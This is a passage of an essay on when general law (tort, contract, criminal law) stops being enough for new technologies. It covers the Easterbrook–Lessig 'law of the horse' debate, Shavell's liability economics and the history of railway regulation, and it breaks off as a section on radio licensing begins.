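# When General Law Stopped Being Enough for New Technologies: Railways, Radio, Aviation, Biotechnology, the Internet and AI Agents

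## General-purpose law and the signs that it is failing

The law that first applies to a new technology is nearly always older than the technology. When accidents, broken promises, trespasses and crimes follow, courts apply general-purpose law, which covers such cases whatever the technology. It consists of tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as careless injury), contract, property and ordinary criminal law. For some technologies, lawmakers later add a specialized regime, meaning law written for one technology, such as its own liability rule, licence, regulator or treaty. They did so for railways, radio, aviation, biotechnology and computer networks. Cars, although deadly, stayed largely under the law of negligence.

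The newest technology to raise the question is the AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

### What the general rules do

Suppose a brewery's steam boiler bursts and wrecks the house next door. Under negligence, the homeowner gets compensation only by showing that the brewery took too little care, for example by skipping inspections. Under strict liability, the homeowner need only show that the boiler caused the damage, however careful the brewery was. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

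Contract, property and criminal law apply to a steam boiler without any rules specific to steam. Contract law covers people who have made promises to each other. If the boiler's maker guaranteed it up to a certain pressure, the brewery can sue on the guarantee. Property law settles who owns what and whom an owner may keep out. Criminal law punishes, but for most serious offences the prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to do harm, knew that harm would follow, or consciously ignored the risk. A worker who wedges the safety valve shut to ruin his employer therefore commits a crime, but forgetting to check the valve is usually not one.

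Strict liability and negligence can lead the brewery to take the same level of care. If x is what the brewery spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do, society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the brewery bears that whole sum, so it has good reason to minimize it. Under negligence, the brewery pays for the harm only if its care falls short of the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at the level of care that minimizes the sum, meeting it is cheaper for the brewery than falling short.

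Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of brewing. If careful brewing still leaves $5 of expected harm per barrel, a brewery counts that $5 among its costs under strict liability but not under negligence, so under negligence it makes too much beer. Shavell extends the point to any behaviour that courts would struggle to write into a standard of care, including research and development.

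Specialized regimes vary more than the word "regulation" suggests. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, mentions bans, limits on use, new remedies for people harmed, and specialist agencies. Some special laws promote a technology. Governments have subsidized railways and high-performance computing, and have made health insurers pay for in vitro fertilization. Other laws, such as traffic rules and technical standards, merely coordinate what people do. A special law can also remove liability, and in the United States a federal one may displace state law, which lawyers call preemption.

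### The law of the horse

In the 1990s, lawyers argued about whether new technologies deserve their own body of law. The argument began at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, where Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told internet lawyers that their field was not a distinct subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) takes its title from a former dean of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no course in "the law of the horse".

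He argues that people need to learn the general rules of law first. Lawsuits involving horses concern sales, kicks, racing licences, veterinary care and prizes at shows. A student who read every case about horse kicks would still know little tort law, because the principles that decide those cases also decide cases that have nothing to do with horses. Anyone who studies one technology's cases in isolation will therefore understand even those cases less well.

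Easterbrook also argued that lawyers' beliefs and predictions about computers are very likely to be false. He expected his own knowledge to be out of date in five years, "if not five months", so he thought any effort to tailor law to the subject was futile.

He also doubted that the general law was in good enough order to build on. Photocopiers were a familiar machine by 1996, yet nobody could say when a researcher was free to copy a journal article. A divided appeals court had just ruled against copying by a company's researchers. An earlier case had gone the other way, and the Supreme Court had split four to four when it reviewed that case. If the law had not caught up with the photocopier, he saw little chance of fitting it to computers. His last premise was that legislatures often make mistakes, especially when technology is moving fast, so they should prefer rules that people can undo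 by private agreement.

Easterbrook's advice was less passive than the joke about horses. He wanted clear rules, new property rights where none existed, and institutions that made bargaining easy. His example of missing property rights was internet addresses, which registrars handed out first come, first served. Satirists had taken the obvious addresses for both sides of the 1996 presidential race. For copying, he imagined files that carried their own terms of use and software that negotiated payment automatically. He was also willing to have Congress amend the copyright statute to cover electronic transmission, reasoning that an author who holds a clear right can always give it away.

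Letting people make their own arrangements depends largely on whether they can bargain. An owner and a user can find each other and agree on a price for copying a work or using an internet address. But a passer-by whom a machine injures in the street never had the chance to negotiate with its owner, so this approach offers that person little.

Lawrence Lessig, then Easterbrook's colleague at Chicago, was in the audience. His reply, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999), argued that law, social norms, market prices and "architecture", the built world as people find it, all constrain behaviour, and that online the architecture is code. His main example was pornography. A shopkeeper can obey a rule against selling it to children because children look like children and can't easily disguise their age. A website operator in 1999 could not tell children from adults, since every request for a page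 looked the same. The old rule had depended on sellers being able to see roughly how old a customer was, a condition that nobody had needed to write down and that did not hold on the internet.

Lessig then argued that lawmakers could change the code. He sketched a statute under which every browser would have a children's mode that told websites the user was a minor, without giving a name, and websites would have to block those users from adult material. He thought the rule would be easy to apply because two companies made 90% of browsers. He also warned that digital identity cards built to check age might certify citizenship too, which would allow far more control than checking age required. Another danger he saw was that people might not notice they were being regulated. A chat room on AOL, then a large online service, held at most 23 people, and users could easily assume that this limit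 was unavoidable when someone had chosen it.

Lessig also described a case in which private arrangements had gone badly. To fight junk email, volunteers kept blacklists of mail servers that spammers could exploit, and subscribers refused all mail from the listed servers. In late 1998 one blacklist added the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had its own methods against spam. Hewlett-Packard, which followed the list, stopped accepting MIT's mail, and MIT planned to refuse Hewlett-Packard's in return. The quarrel ended only when the blacklist's network provider cut it off. Lessig preferred a legal remedy, either the old law of trespass or a new duty to label spam.

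Lessig did not really answer Easterbrook's premise about ignorance. His browser statute depended on a market of two companies, the sort of fact Easterbrook expected to become outdated. But Lessig did show that the same rule does not always produce the same result when applied to a new technology, whereas Easterbrook had largely assumed in his horse argument that it would.

### Which problems call for new law

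Neither man had much to say about why some inventions trouble the law and others do not. Bennett Moses traces the trouble to new conduct. The electric can opener saves time and changes nothing in law, because people could already open cans. In vitro fertilization made it possible to have an embryo outside the body, and no existing rule had been drafted with one in mind. She finds four kinds of legal problem that follow from such changes:

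- People may want special laws to ban, restrict or encourage the new conduct.
- Nobody may be sure how existing law applies. Early computer lawyers argued over whether stored data could count as "writing" for the purposes of a will.
- An existing rule may catch conduct it should leave alone, or miss conduct it should catch.
- A rule may have become obsolete because the premise that justified it no longer holds.

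Only the demand for special laws points directly to a specialized regime. A court can resolve legal uncertainty by deciding a case, and a legislature can narrow an over-broad rule for everyone without mentioning the technology that exposed the problem.

In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) argue that lawyers should ask what kind of uncertainty they face. It may be about application (whether and how existing law covers the conduct), norms (whether the law still achieves its aims), or institutions (who has the authority, competence and legitimacy to decide). Any technology can raise all three, and an old one can raise them again when people start using it differently. Lawyers usually ask instead whether a technology is "exceptional", calling for new law if it is and relying on existing law if it isn't. Crootof and Ard think this leads specialists in each technology to work separately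 and repeat work that others have already done.

The most thorough recent defence of the older law is Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). It describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and follows that cycle from the printing press to ChatGPT. Dickinson thinks the legislation usually turns out badly, for three main reasons. Lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed rules would need. Large firms are better organized than the public and tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. And procedure has made agency rules so slow to revise that they may outlast the technology they were written for. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. The largest platforms could afford to stay in the state, but Bluesky, a small network, left, and Mastodon, another,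 said it did not have the means to comply.

Dickinson accepts that law may need to change, but argues that changes should be "rare, modest, and general". His history leans heavily on print, broadcasting, video games and the internet, where much of the fear was about what people would read, watch or say. It is therefore good evidence about moral panics but weaker evidence about machines that crush or burn people. Crootof and Ard add that waiting benefits some parties too. A permissive approach leaves the people harmed to organize and press for rules. If they are many and scattered while the firms are few and rich, an early mistake in the firms' favour may never be corrected. The imbalance between a scattered public and a concentrated industry is therefore a reason to avoid both hasty legislation and delay.

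Whether general law is enough may also differ within one field. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives tort a "vital role" in dealing with frontier AI and related products such as drones, but finds it weakest at governing how developers build frontier models.

### When liability deters too little

Economists ask whether the prospect of a lawsuit will make a firm careful enough. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that bear on whether society should rely on lawsuits after the harm or on safety rules before it: differences in knowledge about the risk, the chance that those responsible could not pay, the chance that nobody would sue them, and administrative cost.

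Liability often has the advantage over regulation because the people involved know more about a risk than a regulator does. In an earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) asks how much an official could know about a particular tree in someone's backyard. With medical or ecological risks, an expert agency can know more than the firm, and a firm that underestimates its own danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for any harm. Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, because lawsuits cost nothing until something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. Shavell cites estimates that running the system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. When a suit would cost more than the harm, no victim will bring one, even if a trivial precaution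 would have prevented the loss.

The chance that an injurer cannot pay damages or will never be sued can only weaken deterrence. Victims may not sue because the harm appears decades later, because it is spread thinly over many people, or because they cannot trace its cause. A lung cancer, for example, might come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither.

In the 1983 model, a firm weighs the cost of care against its expected liability, p(x) × q × min(h, y). Here p(x) is the chance of harm at care level x, q is the chance that someone sues, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm h and the firm's assets y. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $500,000 precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the firm cannot lose more than $10 million, so even if it is certain to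 be sued, its expected liability is only $100,000. It therefore has a financial incentive to skip the precaution.

The firm would need assets of $50 million before the precaution paid for itself, even if victims were certain to sue. If they sued only half the time, a firm worth the full $100 million would just break even. Switching from negligence to strict liability would not help, because the firm can lose only its $10 million under either rule.

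Compulsory insurance might lead such a firm to take the precaution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, explains that premiums priced to the risk make a firm pay for its expected losses in advance and over time. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be about $1 million without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the firm would take the precaution. The state has to require the policy, since a firm gains little by insuring against losses it would never have to bear. The paper reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that firms behave this way when they cannot pay. But Shavell points out that an insurer who cannot observe how careful a firm is cannot set the premium to match, and full cover then weakens the firm's reason to take care. His other remedies include minimum assets for anyone entering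 the business, criminal penalties, direct safety rules, and liability for a richer party that has some control over the firm.

Safety rules also have a weakness: a regulator that can't tell how much harm each party could cause must set one standard for all, so safe parties spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. In Shavell's example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm and knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. The best rule it can set requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this rule if each party owns $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of being sued, but the rule does better if each owns $60,000 and faces a 50% chance. Using both is often best. In the $80,000 case, the ideal standard then drops to $70, because the fear of lawsuits leads most parties to spend more than that anyway. For this kind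 of risk, the choice between general law and special rules therefore depends partly on quantities that someone could try to measure.

### Failure signals and triggers

A failure signal is an observable sign that general-purpose law is not doing its job for a technology. There are seven to look for.

- A liability gap exists when serious harm occurs and existing law makes no one answerable for it.
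- Poor fit means that an old rule, applied as written, forbids or excuses far more than its purpose requires.
- Conflicting rulings are decisions in which courts reach opposite results on like facts, or reward the less careful party.
- An authority gap exists when no court, state or official has power over the whole activity.
- A coordination failure occurs when users who each act lawfully spoil the technology for one another.
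- An unpayable loss is possible harm that exceeds what those responsible own or can insure.
- Hidden risk means that firms hold the facts needed to judge the danger, and lawsuits do not bring those facts out.

None of these signs proves that a specialized regime would do better. Appeals courts may resolve conflicting rulings, and a regulator may know even less about a hidden risk than the courts do.

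A trigger is the event, often a disaster or a court ruling, that turns an existing failure signal into legislation. The $10 million firm shows a signal, the unpayable loss, from the day it opens. The trigger would be the harm itself, but at odds of 1% it will probably never happen, and the legislature may then never take up the matter. A frightening event may also produce a statute when the older rules were working well, which is Dickinson's complaint. Deciding whether the older rules were failing requires evidence of the signal from before the event, because almost any law can be made to look inadequate after a disaster.

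## Railways: accidents, freight rates and the first regulators

Steam railways strained general-purpose law in two ways. Trains killed and injured people whom the law left without compensation, and railway companies gave some customers secret discounts that those customers' competitors could rarely prove. Britain dealt with the accidents first, while the United States created its first federal regulator to deal with the prices.

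### Deaths without a remedy

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. William Huskisson, a Member of Parliament, fell onto the tracks that day and died that night, according to the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's railway regulator. A man injured by a railway's negligence could sue it, but if he died, nobody could. This rule came from Baker v Bolton (1808), a stagecoach case in which a husband could recover nothing for the death of his wife. If an injured man died before his lawsuit was over, the suit ended, and his family had to pay its costs as well as his doctors' bills.

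Killing a passenger could therefore be cheaper for a railway than breaking his leg. Lord Campbell, the lawyer and politician who led the campaign to change the rule, made this point in the House of Lords in May 1846. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, he joked that a railway company would be very sorry to break one of the Lord Chancellor's limbs, because it would have to pay him, but would not care a farthing if it killed him outright.

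The nearest thing to a penalty was the deodand, a medieval rule under which the Crown took any movable object that had caused a death. The word means a thing to be given to God, and in Catholic England the money was supposed to pay for masses for the dead person's soul. An inquest jury, made up of local men who investigated sudden deaths with a coroner, chose the object and valued it. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a jury in thirteenth-century London that chose a stair worth sixpence because a drunk man had fallen from the top of it.

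By the 1840s few lawyers would defend the details of deodand law. Campbell went through them in a speech recorded in Hansard, when he introduced a bill to abolish deodands in February 1845. The Crown took a ship and its cargo if a man fell from it into fresh water, but not if he fell into salt water. A church bell that dropped on someone was exempt because the church had consecrated it.

Juries began applying the old rule of deodand to railway deaths. A locomotive was worth far more than a stair, and juries chose the amount according to how badly they thought the company had behaved. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading. The company had put its third-class carriages close to the engine, and the heavy goods that made up most of the train crushed them. Nine people died. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and set a deodand of £1,000.

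The families had no right to deodand money, which belonged to the Crown or to a local landowner or institution to whom the Crown had granted it. After Sonning, *The Times* reported that the friends of each victim would get £100, but the lord of the manor, a Mr Palmer, wrote to the paper that it was doubtful whether the money was his. The Great Western's accounts record no payment to him, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured. Campbell slightly overstated the point when he told the Lords that relatives got nothing from deodands. Kirton-Darling has found cases in which they did, including that of Robert Cocking, a stuntman who died in 1837 when his parachute failed. The Treasury received the parachute as a deodand and gave it to a fund for his widow.

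Judges also kept cancelling the large awards. According to Campbell, a deodand was not a punishment, and it did not apply where the owner's gross carelessness had caused the death, because that was manslaughter. A jury that recorded gross carelessness to justify a heavy deodand therefore gave the judges a reason to strike it out. The Court of Queen's Bench had almost always struck out such deodands for ten years.

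Thomas Wakley, a coroner and MP who had founded the medical journal *The Lancet*, described one such case to the Commons in July 1846 (Hansard). After a fatal accident on the London and Birmingham Railway, his jury found that the company had kept employing a man with a record of serious misconduct, and it set a deodand of £2,000. Expecting trouble, Wakley had the Attorney General and then another leading barrister check the paperwork. Both approved it, but the Court of Queen's Bench still threw it out.

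Before 1846, then, the law left a liability gap because the bereaved had no claim. It was also a poor fit, because the only available penalty fell on blameless owners and spared the worst ones.

Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, thought deodands barbarous but also called them the only security against reckless killing. Campbell therefore would not abolish them without also giving families a claim, which he proposed in a second bill. Some MPs worried about the consequences. Sir James Graham pointed out that a single colliery explosion could kill about ninety men, and that the owners might then face eighty or ninety lawsuits. The Attorney General disliked the idea that a company would owe very different sums for an artisan and for a man with £10,000 a year who died in the same crash. The railways also had influence in Parliament. Campbell told the Lords in April 1846 that he had heard one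 company alone could muster eighty votes in the Commons, according to Hansard.

Parliament passed both bills that August. Deodands ended on 1 September, and under the Fatal Accidents Act close relatives could claim damages whenever the dead person could have sued if he had lived. The jury divided the damages among them. According to Hansard, Campbell expected awards big enough to teach a lesson to companies that skimped on equipment or hired incompetent staff.

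The Fatal Accidents Act contained nothing specific to railways and applied equally to coaches and coal mines. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, had assured the Commons that it would create no new ground of liability. It extended an existing one to deaths, as Scottish law already did. Much of the pressure for the Act came from railway deaths, but Parliament responded by fixing a gap in general law, the kind of reform Dickinson recommends.

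### Injured workers

The new Act did much less for railway workers. It gave a family only the claim that the dead man would have had, and an injured worker often had none because of the fellow-servant rule. An employer ordinarily had to pay when an employee carelessly hurt someone in the course of the job, but under this rule it did not have to pay if the victim was a fellow employee. A driver injured in a train wreck caused by a signalman's mistake therefore could not sue the company, although the passengers could.

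The leading American case arose from such a mistake. Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Railroad at two dollars a day. In 1837 an accident threw him to the ground and a railway car ran over his right hand, as Friedman recounts in *Work Accidents*. Farwell said other employees had caused the accident by leaving a switch in the wrong position. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), the highest court of Massachusetts rejected his claim. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that a worker accepts the ordinary risks of a job, including careless colleagues, and that his wages compensate him for them. He also thought that workers were well placed to watch one another.

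Neither reason suited a railway. Farwell could hardly supervise a switch while he was on an engine still approaching it. Higher pay for dangerous work may compensate workers in advance, but it gives the company a reason to improve safety only if workers notice the improvement and will then accept lower pay. Farwell could still have sued the man who left the switch open, but that man was unlikely to have the money to pay damages.

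English judges arrived at the same rule, though legal historians disagree about when. The usual answer is Priestley v Fowler (1837), in which an overloaded delivery van overturned and broke an employee's leg. *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence* (Stein, 2003) argues that this case was a failed attempt to make masters owe their servants a duty of care, and traces the rule instead to Hutchinson v York, an 1850 railway case. Either way, judges had made the gap and kept it. *Victorian Tort Liability For Workplace Injuries* (Stein, 2008) finds that English judges, especially those of the Court of Exchequer, interpreted the law to resist employers' liability.

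The law left many people unprotected. The Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015) gives 788 deaths among British railway workers in 1874 and 734 in 1887, or about two a day.

### Inspectors who could mostly advise

Parliament had begun to supervise railways before it gave bereaved families a claim. The UK's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line. The Board could also demand a report of every accident that injured someone and send inspectors onto the railway. A company that wilfully withheld a report faced a penalty of £20 a day, and an officer who wilfully made a false one committed a crime. To keep inspectors independent, no one could be appointed as an inspector if they had been a director or officer of a railway company within the past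 year.

These powers were mainly for gathering information. The returns let a single office compare all crashes, whereas a negligence suit could establish fault in only one. At first, inspectors could not keep a new line closed even if they thought it dangerous, but Parliament added a power to postpone openings in 1842. Inspectors held their first accident inquiry in August 1840, though Parliament did not formalize these investigations until 1871.

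The inspectors achieved much by visiting railways and asking for changes. Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate* describes how one of the first inspectors, Captain Melhuish, noticed that clocks in different towns disagreed by 10 to 15 minutes. This was dangerous as well as inconvenient, because companies then kept trains apart only by leaving time between them. He suggested that every railway use London time. From 1858 the inspectors published the standards they expected new lines to meet, but on lines already open they could mostly only recommend changes.

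On 28 December 1879, the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, killing all 75 people on the train crossing it, and people asked whether the state should go further. One proposal was to have inspectors supervise the construction of bridges. Joseph Chamberlain, who was in charge of the inspectors as President of the Board of Trade, rejected it. He argued that requiring officials to correct and guarantee engineers' designs would hold back an industry that had done a great deal for the country, and would replace the engineer's real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office".

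This argument has some merit. An official who inspects dozens of bridges knows each one less well than its designer does, and a designer whose drawings the government has approved can cite that approval if the bridge collapses. An inspector had passed the Tay Bridge before it opened. But the inquiry into its collapse put most of the blame on the engineer, Thomas Bouch, so his responsibility was real, and it had not prevented the disaster.

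Chamberlain's argument was also about approving designs, so it has less force against a rule that specifies what equipment must do and leaves the company's engineers to work out how. Within a decade Parliament had to decide on such a rule.

### Armagh

For years the inspectors had been urging companies to adopt block signalling and continuous brakes. The block system divides a line into sections, and signalmen let only one train into each section at a time. A continuous brake works on every carriage in the train, and an automatic one also applies itself if the train comes apart. Many companies had installed both on at least some of their lines, but the law did not require any company to do so.

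On 12 June 1889 a full train of 15 vehicles left Armagh, in Ireland, and failed to reach the top of a steep hill. The crew divided the train to take the front part up first. The train had a continuous brake but not an automatic one, so the rear carriages lost their braking when they were detached, and nobody had secured them properly. They rolled back down the hill into the next train, which had left Armagh 20 minutes after the first, as the time-interval system allowed. The crash killed 80 people and injured 260. An automatic brake would have engaged on the rear carriages as soon as they came loose, and block signalling would have kept the second train off that stretch of line until the first was clear.

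The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law 79 days later. It let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt the block system and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines. The Board could also require interlocking, a mechanical link that stops a signalman from clearing a signal when the points are set the wrong way. The brakes had to act instantly, work on every vehicle, apply themselves if the connection failed and be in everyday use.

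The Act did not prescribe a make of brake. A company's engineers still had to choose one and answer for it, so Chamberlain's objection mostly did not apply. Armagh was also a fair test of leaving companies solely responsible for their brakes, since the company there had sent a crowded train up a steep hill with the wrong kind. In 1901 no passenger died in a train accident on British railways. The Act was not the only cause, since many companies were already installing the equipment.

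Passengers' families had been able to sue for 43 years by then, yet negligence law had not led railway companies to fit automatic brakes on every train. Part of the reason may be that the courts read the Fatal Accidents Act as covering only the family's financial loss. Many of the passengers at Armagh were children on a Sunday-school outing, and the death of a child who earned nothing brought little in damages. A company that compared the price of new brakes with its likely payouts would have left out much of the harm.

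The Armagh accident triggered the 1889 Act, but inspectors had already collected the evidence for it and recommended the remedy under the earlier, voluntary arrangement.

### Couplers and the end of the fellow-servant rule in America

On American railways, one of the most dangerous jobs was joining freight cars. A brakeman stood between two cars and guided an iron link into place by hand as they met. Other brakemen ran along the roofs of moving trains to apply the brakes, car by car. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required interstate railways to use couplers that locked on impact and to include enough cars with power brakes in each train for the driver to control it from the engine. If a car without the required coupler injured a worker, the Act also barred the railway from defending itself by arguing that he had accepted the risk.

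The fellow-servant rule lasted longer. Congress tried to abolish it for railways in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck down the law because it also covered workers not involved in interstate commerce. The narrower Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 survived. It made an interstate railway liable to its workers for the carelessness of any employee. A worker who had been careless himself now received less money, where earlier he would usually have lost the case. He still had to prove that someone at the railway had been negligent, so Congress had built a specialized regime out of an ordinary tort.

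The equipment rule appears, from official figures, to have reduced the coupling deaths it was meant to prevent. In the year to June 1893, 2,727 American railway employees died at work, or one in 320, and 433 of them died coupling cars. By the early 1900s, yearly coupling deaths had roughly halved, even though the railways employed more people. Total deaths kept rising and reached 4,534 in the year to June 1907, or one worker in 369. About 2,600 died in the year to June 1909, the first full year after the liability Act, but traffic had dropped after the financial panic of 1907, so the fall is weak evidence that the Act worked. The coupling figures are better evidence for the equipment rule because they cover only the kind of accident that the required device was meant to prevent.

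### Secret rates

Freight rates posed a different problem, because the general law already forbade much of what people complained about. A railway was a common carrier, a business that offers to carry goods for anyone. Unlike a shopkeeper, who may charge each customer whatever that customer will pay, a common carrier had to charge reasonable prices and treat customers in like circumstances alike. The common law still left railways considerable freedom to set their rates, as the legal historian James Ely explains in a symposium by Kearney, Speta and colleagues, *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act* (2012).

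The best account of how railways evaded the duty is the first annual report of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that Congress set up to stop them. The report was published in December 1887, and the New Zealand Government, which ran its own railways, reprinted it in *Railway Rates, Etc., United States of America* (1888). Large shippers made private bargains with a railway's freight agent. The agent might refund part of the price as a rebate, bill for less freight than the customer had sent, or put the goods in a cheaper class. Often the only record was in a notebook he carried. He could give a merchant a special rate one day and wipe out its advantage the next by giving a competitor a better one.

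Railway rebates could determine which companies stayed in business. Independent oil producers in Pennsylvania complained that the railways gave rebates to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which was already big enough to undersell them.

The Commission had no doubt that courts would have found many of these bargains illegal, but hardly anyone brought a proper case. The Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce, under Shelby Cullom of Illinois, had investigated why and issued what is known as the Cullom Report in January 1886. The shipper had to prove that a rate was unreasonable, or that somebody else was paying less, and nearly all the evidence was in the railway's books and its employees' memories. Albert Fink, who managed the big eastern railways' joint arrangements on rates, admitted that many claims were too small to justify a lawsuit.

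John Kernan, the chairman of New York's railroad commission, wrote to the committee that cost and uncertainty had made the lawsuit "obsolete and useless" as a remedy. He suggested that doubters read the five volumes of testimony from an earlier state inquiry into the railways and then try to decide whether a given rate was fair, which no jury could do in an ordinary trial.

Shippers also feared retaliation, because a merchant who sued a railway usually had to keep using it, and the company could raise his rates. According to the Commission, merchants who discovered that a rival had a rebate were more likely to ask for one themselves than to go to court. This is Shavell's problem of the injurer whom nobody sues, although here the victims knew who the injurer was. The closest failure signal is hidden risk, but the companies were hiding prices rather than dangers.

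The Commission added that nobody was sure how far the old rules applied. Those rules had developed around public roads, on which anyone could drive a wagon, whereas a railway company owned its road and allowed only its own trains on it. In the meantime, the companies made their own rules, and customers put up with them because a test case would have been difficult and expensive.

The senators concluded that the common law "wholly fails" to protect shippers from unreasonable or discriminatory rates. They argued that if shippers had no effective remedy, there was no need to ask how many had suffered, because a railway should not judge complaints against itself. This is a sound argument for an impartial tribunal, but it is little evidence of how much harm the secret rates did. The committee had a single clerk and no experts, so it could not measure that harm. It also conceded that some differences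 in price were justified and that outsiders could seldom tell which.

### From Munn to the Interstate Commerce Commission

The states had tried to regulate rates first. In the early 1870s, under pressure from a farmers' movement called the Grange, several Midwestern legislatures capped what railways and grain warehouses could charge. The warehouse owners and railways challenged the caps in court, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in Munn v. Illinois (1877), a case about Chicago grain warehouses, and in the railway cases it decided at the same time. It held that a state could regulate the prices of a private business in which the public had an interest.

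A state's power over prices was of limited use because so much freight crossed its borders. By the end of 1887 the country had almost 138,000 miles of railway, and the Commission believed that at least 1,200 companies took part in interstate traffic. The Cullom Report explicitly described an authority gap, with most of the railways' operations beyond the states' jurisdiction and, until Congress acted, outside any government's control.

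In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not forbid railways from charging more for a shorter trip when the journey crossed state lines. The Wabash railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Prices like these were common, because railways competed for traffic at larger towns and often faced no competition at smaller ones. An Illinois law forbade such pricing, but the Court held that only Congress could regulate interstate commerce. Congress had not yet regulated railway rates.

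The Wabash ruling triggered federal legislation that had been stalled for years. Congressman John Reagan of Texas introduced a bill in 1878, and versions of it kept passing the House and failing in the Senate, as Strub recounts in *With Iron Interlaced*. Reagan wanted the courts to enforce bans on rebates and on pooling, in which competing railways divided up their traffic or revenue. Cullom's bill, which passed the Senate in 1885, relied on a commission and did not mention pools. Within months of Wabash, the two houses agreed on a compromise that combined Cullom's commission with Reagan's ban on pools. President Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887.

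Several clauses of the US *Interstate Commerce Act* correspond to the obstacles that shippers had described. Railways had to print their rates, keep copies at every station and charge exactly what they had printed. The Commission could demand a company's books and question its officers, which addressed the difficulty of getting evidence. It could open an inquiry on its own initiative and hear complaints from people who had lost nothing themselves, so a merchant no longer had to put his own business at risk. If a case went to court, the judge had to accept the Commission's findings unless the railway produced evidence against them, and a shipper who won also recovered his lawyer's fee.

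The Commission achieved less than its design promised, because it could not enforce its own orders. When a railway ignored one, the Commission had to go to court, where judges let both sides bring new evidence and decided the facts afresh. The Supreme Court approved that practice in 1897 and ruled in the same year that the Commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set a reasonable one. Congress had given questions of fact to specialists because courts could not cope with them, but the courts were now deciding them again. By 1903 the Commission was reporting that its orders had "no binding effect". Congress did not give it power to set maximum rates until the Hepburn Act of 1906. The early Commission was still of some use, and the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* counts the railways' annual reports to it among the law's successes.

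### Did the railways want it?

Partly because the Commission was weak, historians have asked whom Congress created it to serve. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that railway leaders were the most important advocates of federal regulation. They had tried to keep prices up by forming pools, but every member could gain by secretly undercutting the rest, and no court would enforce the agreement. A federal law against rebates offered a way to stop the undercutting.

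Some of the evidence supports Kolko's argument that the railways themselves wanted federal regulation. A price war had driven rates down by 20% by 1886, and many railway managers had given up on voluntary agreements. The Cullom Report noted an "increasing readiness" among leading railway men to accept help from Congress. Kolko's case is stronger for the Elkins Act of 1903, which James Logan of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote. The Act tightened the ban on rebates, dropped imprisonment as a penalty and gave the Commission no power to set rates.

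Other historians explain the Act differently. Lee Benson pointed to New York merchants, who thought the railways' rates favoured the rest of the country over them. Edward Purcell pointed to the independent oil producers, whose campaign led to Reagan's bill. Robert Harbeson thought the law served the public interest, while Albro Martin called the final Act "pure compromise in the worst American tradition".

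The Act of 1887 fits Kolko's account poorly. It outlawed pools, which the railways wanted the law to permit and enforce. The railway representatives who argued against legislation told the Cullom committee that competition and the common law already protected shippers adequately, and the senators found near-unanimous support for federal action only after "omitting those who speak for the railroad interests". The timing also counts against Kolko's account. Reagan's bill was eight years old by the time the committee noticed the railway men's new readiness. By then many of them regarded some kind of law as inevitable, which gave them a reason to influence its contents even if they didn't want it. After it passed, the railways fought the Commission's orders in court.

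A clause could suit the railways without the railways being behind it. The railroad commissioners of Kansas, who were state officials, also proposed making rate agreements between competing companies legally binding once a federal commission had found the rates reasonable. They had seen price wars end in higher charges for local farmers and merchants, who had no other line to use.

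## Radio: interference and the federal licence

On the railways, the law mostly dealt with one party hurting or overcharging another. But radio stations could ruin one another's service even when all of them were careful and obeyed the law. The United States began licensing transmitters in 1912, lost control of them in 1926 and set up a new system in 1927, a few months after a Chicago judge had begun to address the interference under ordinary law.

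### Why stations clash

A transmitter sends out waves at a steady rate, its frequency, and a receiver picks out one station by responding only to that frequency. In the 1920s people usually spoke of wavelength rather than frequency. Wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency, so a station at 500 kilocycles (500,000 waves a second) has a wavelength of 600 metres.

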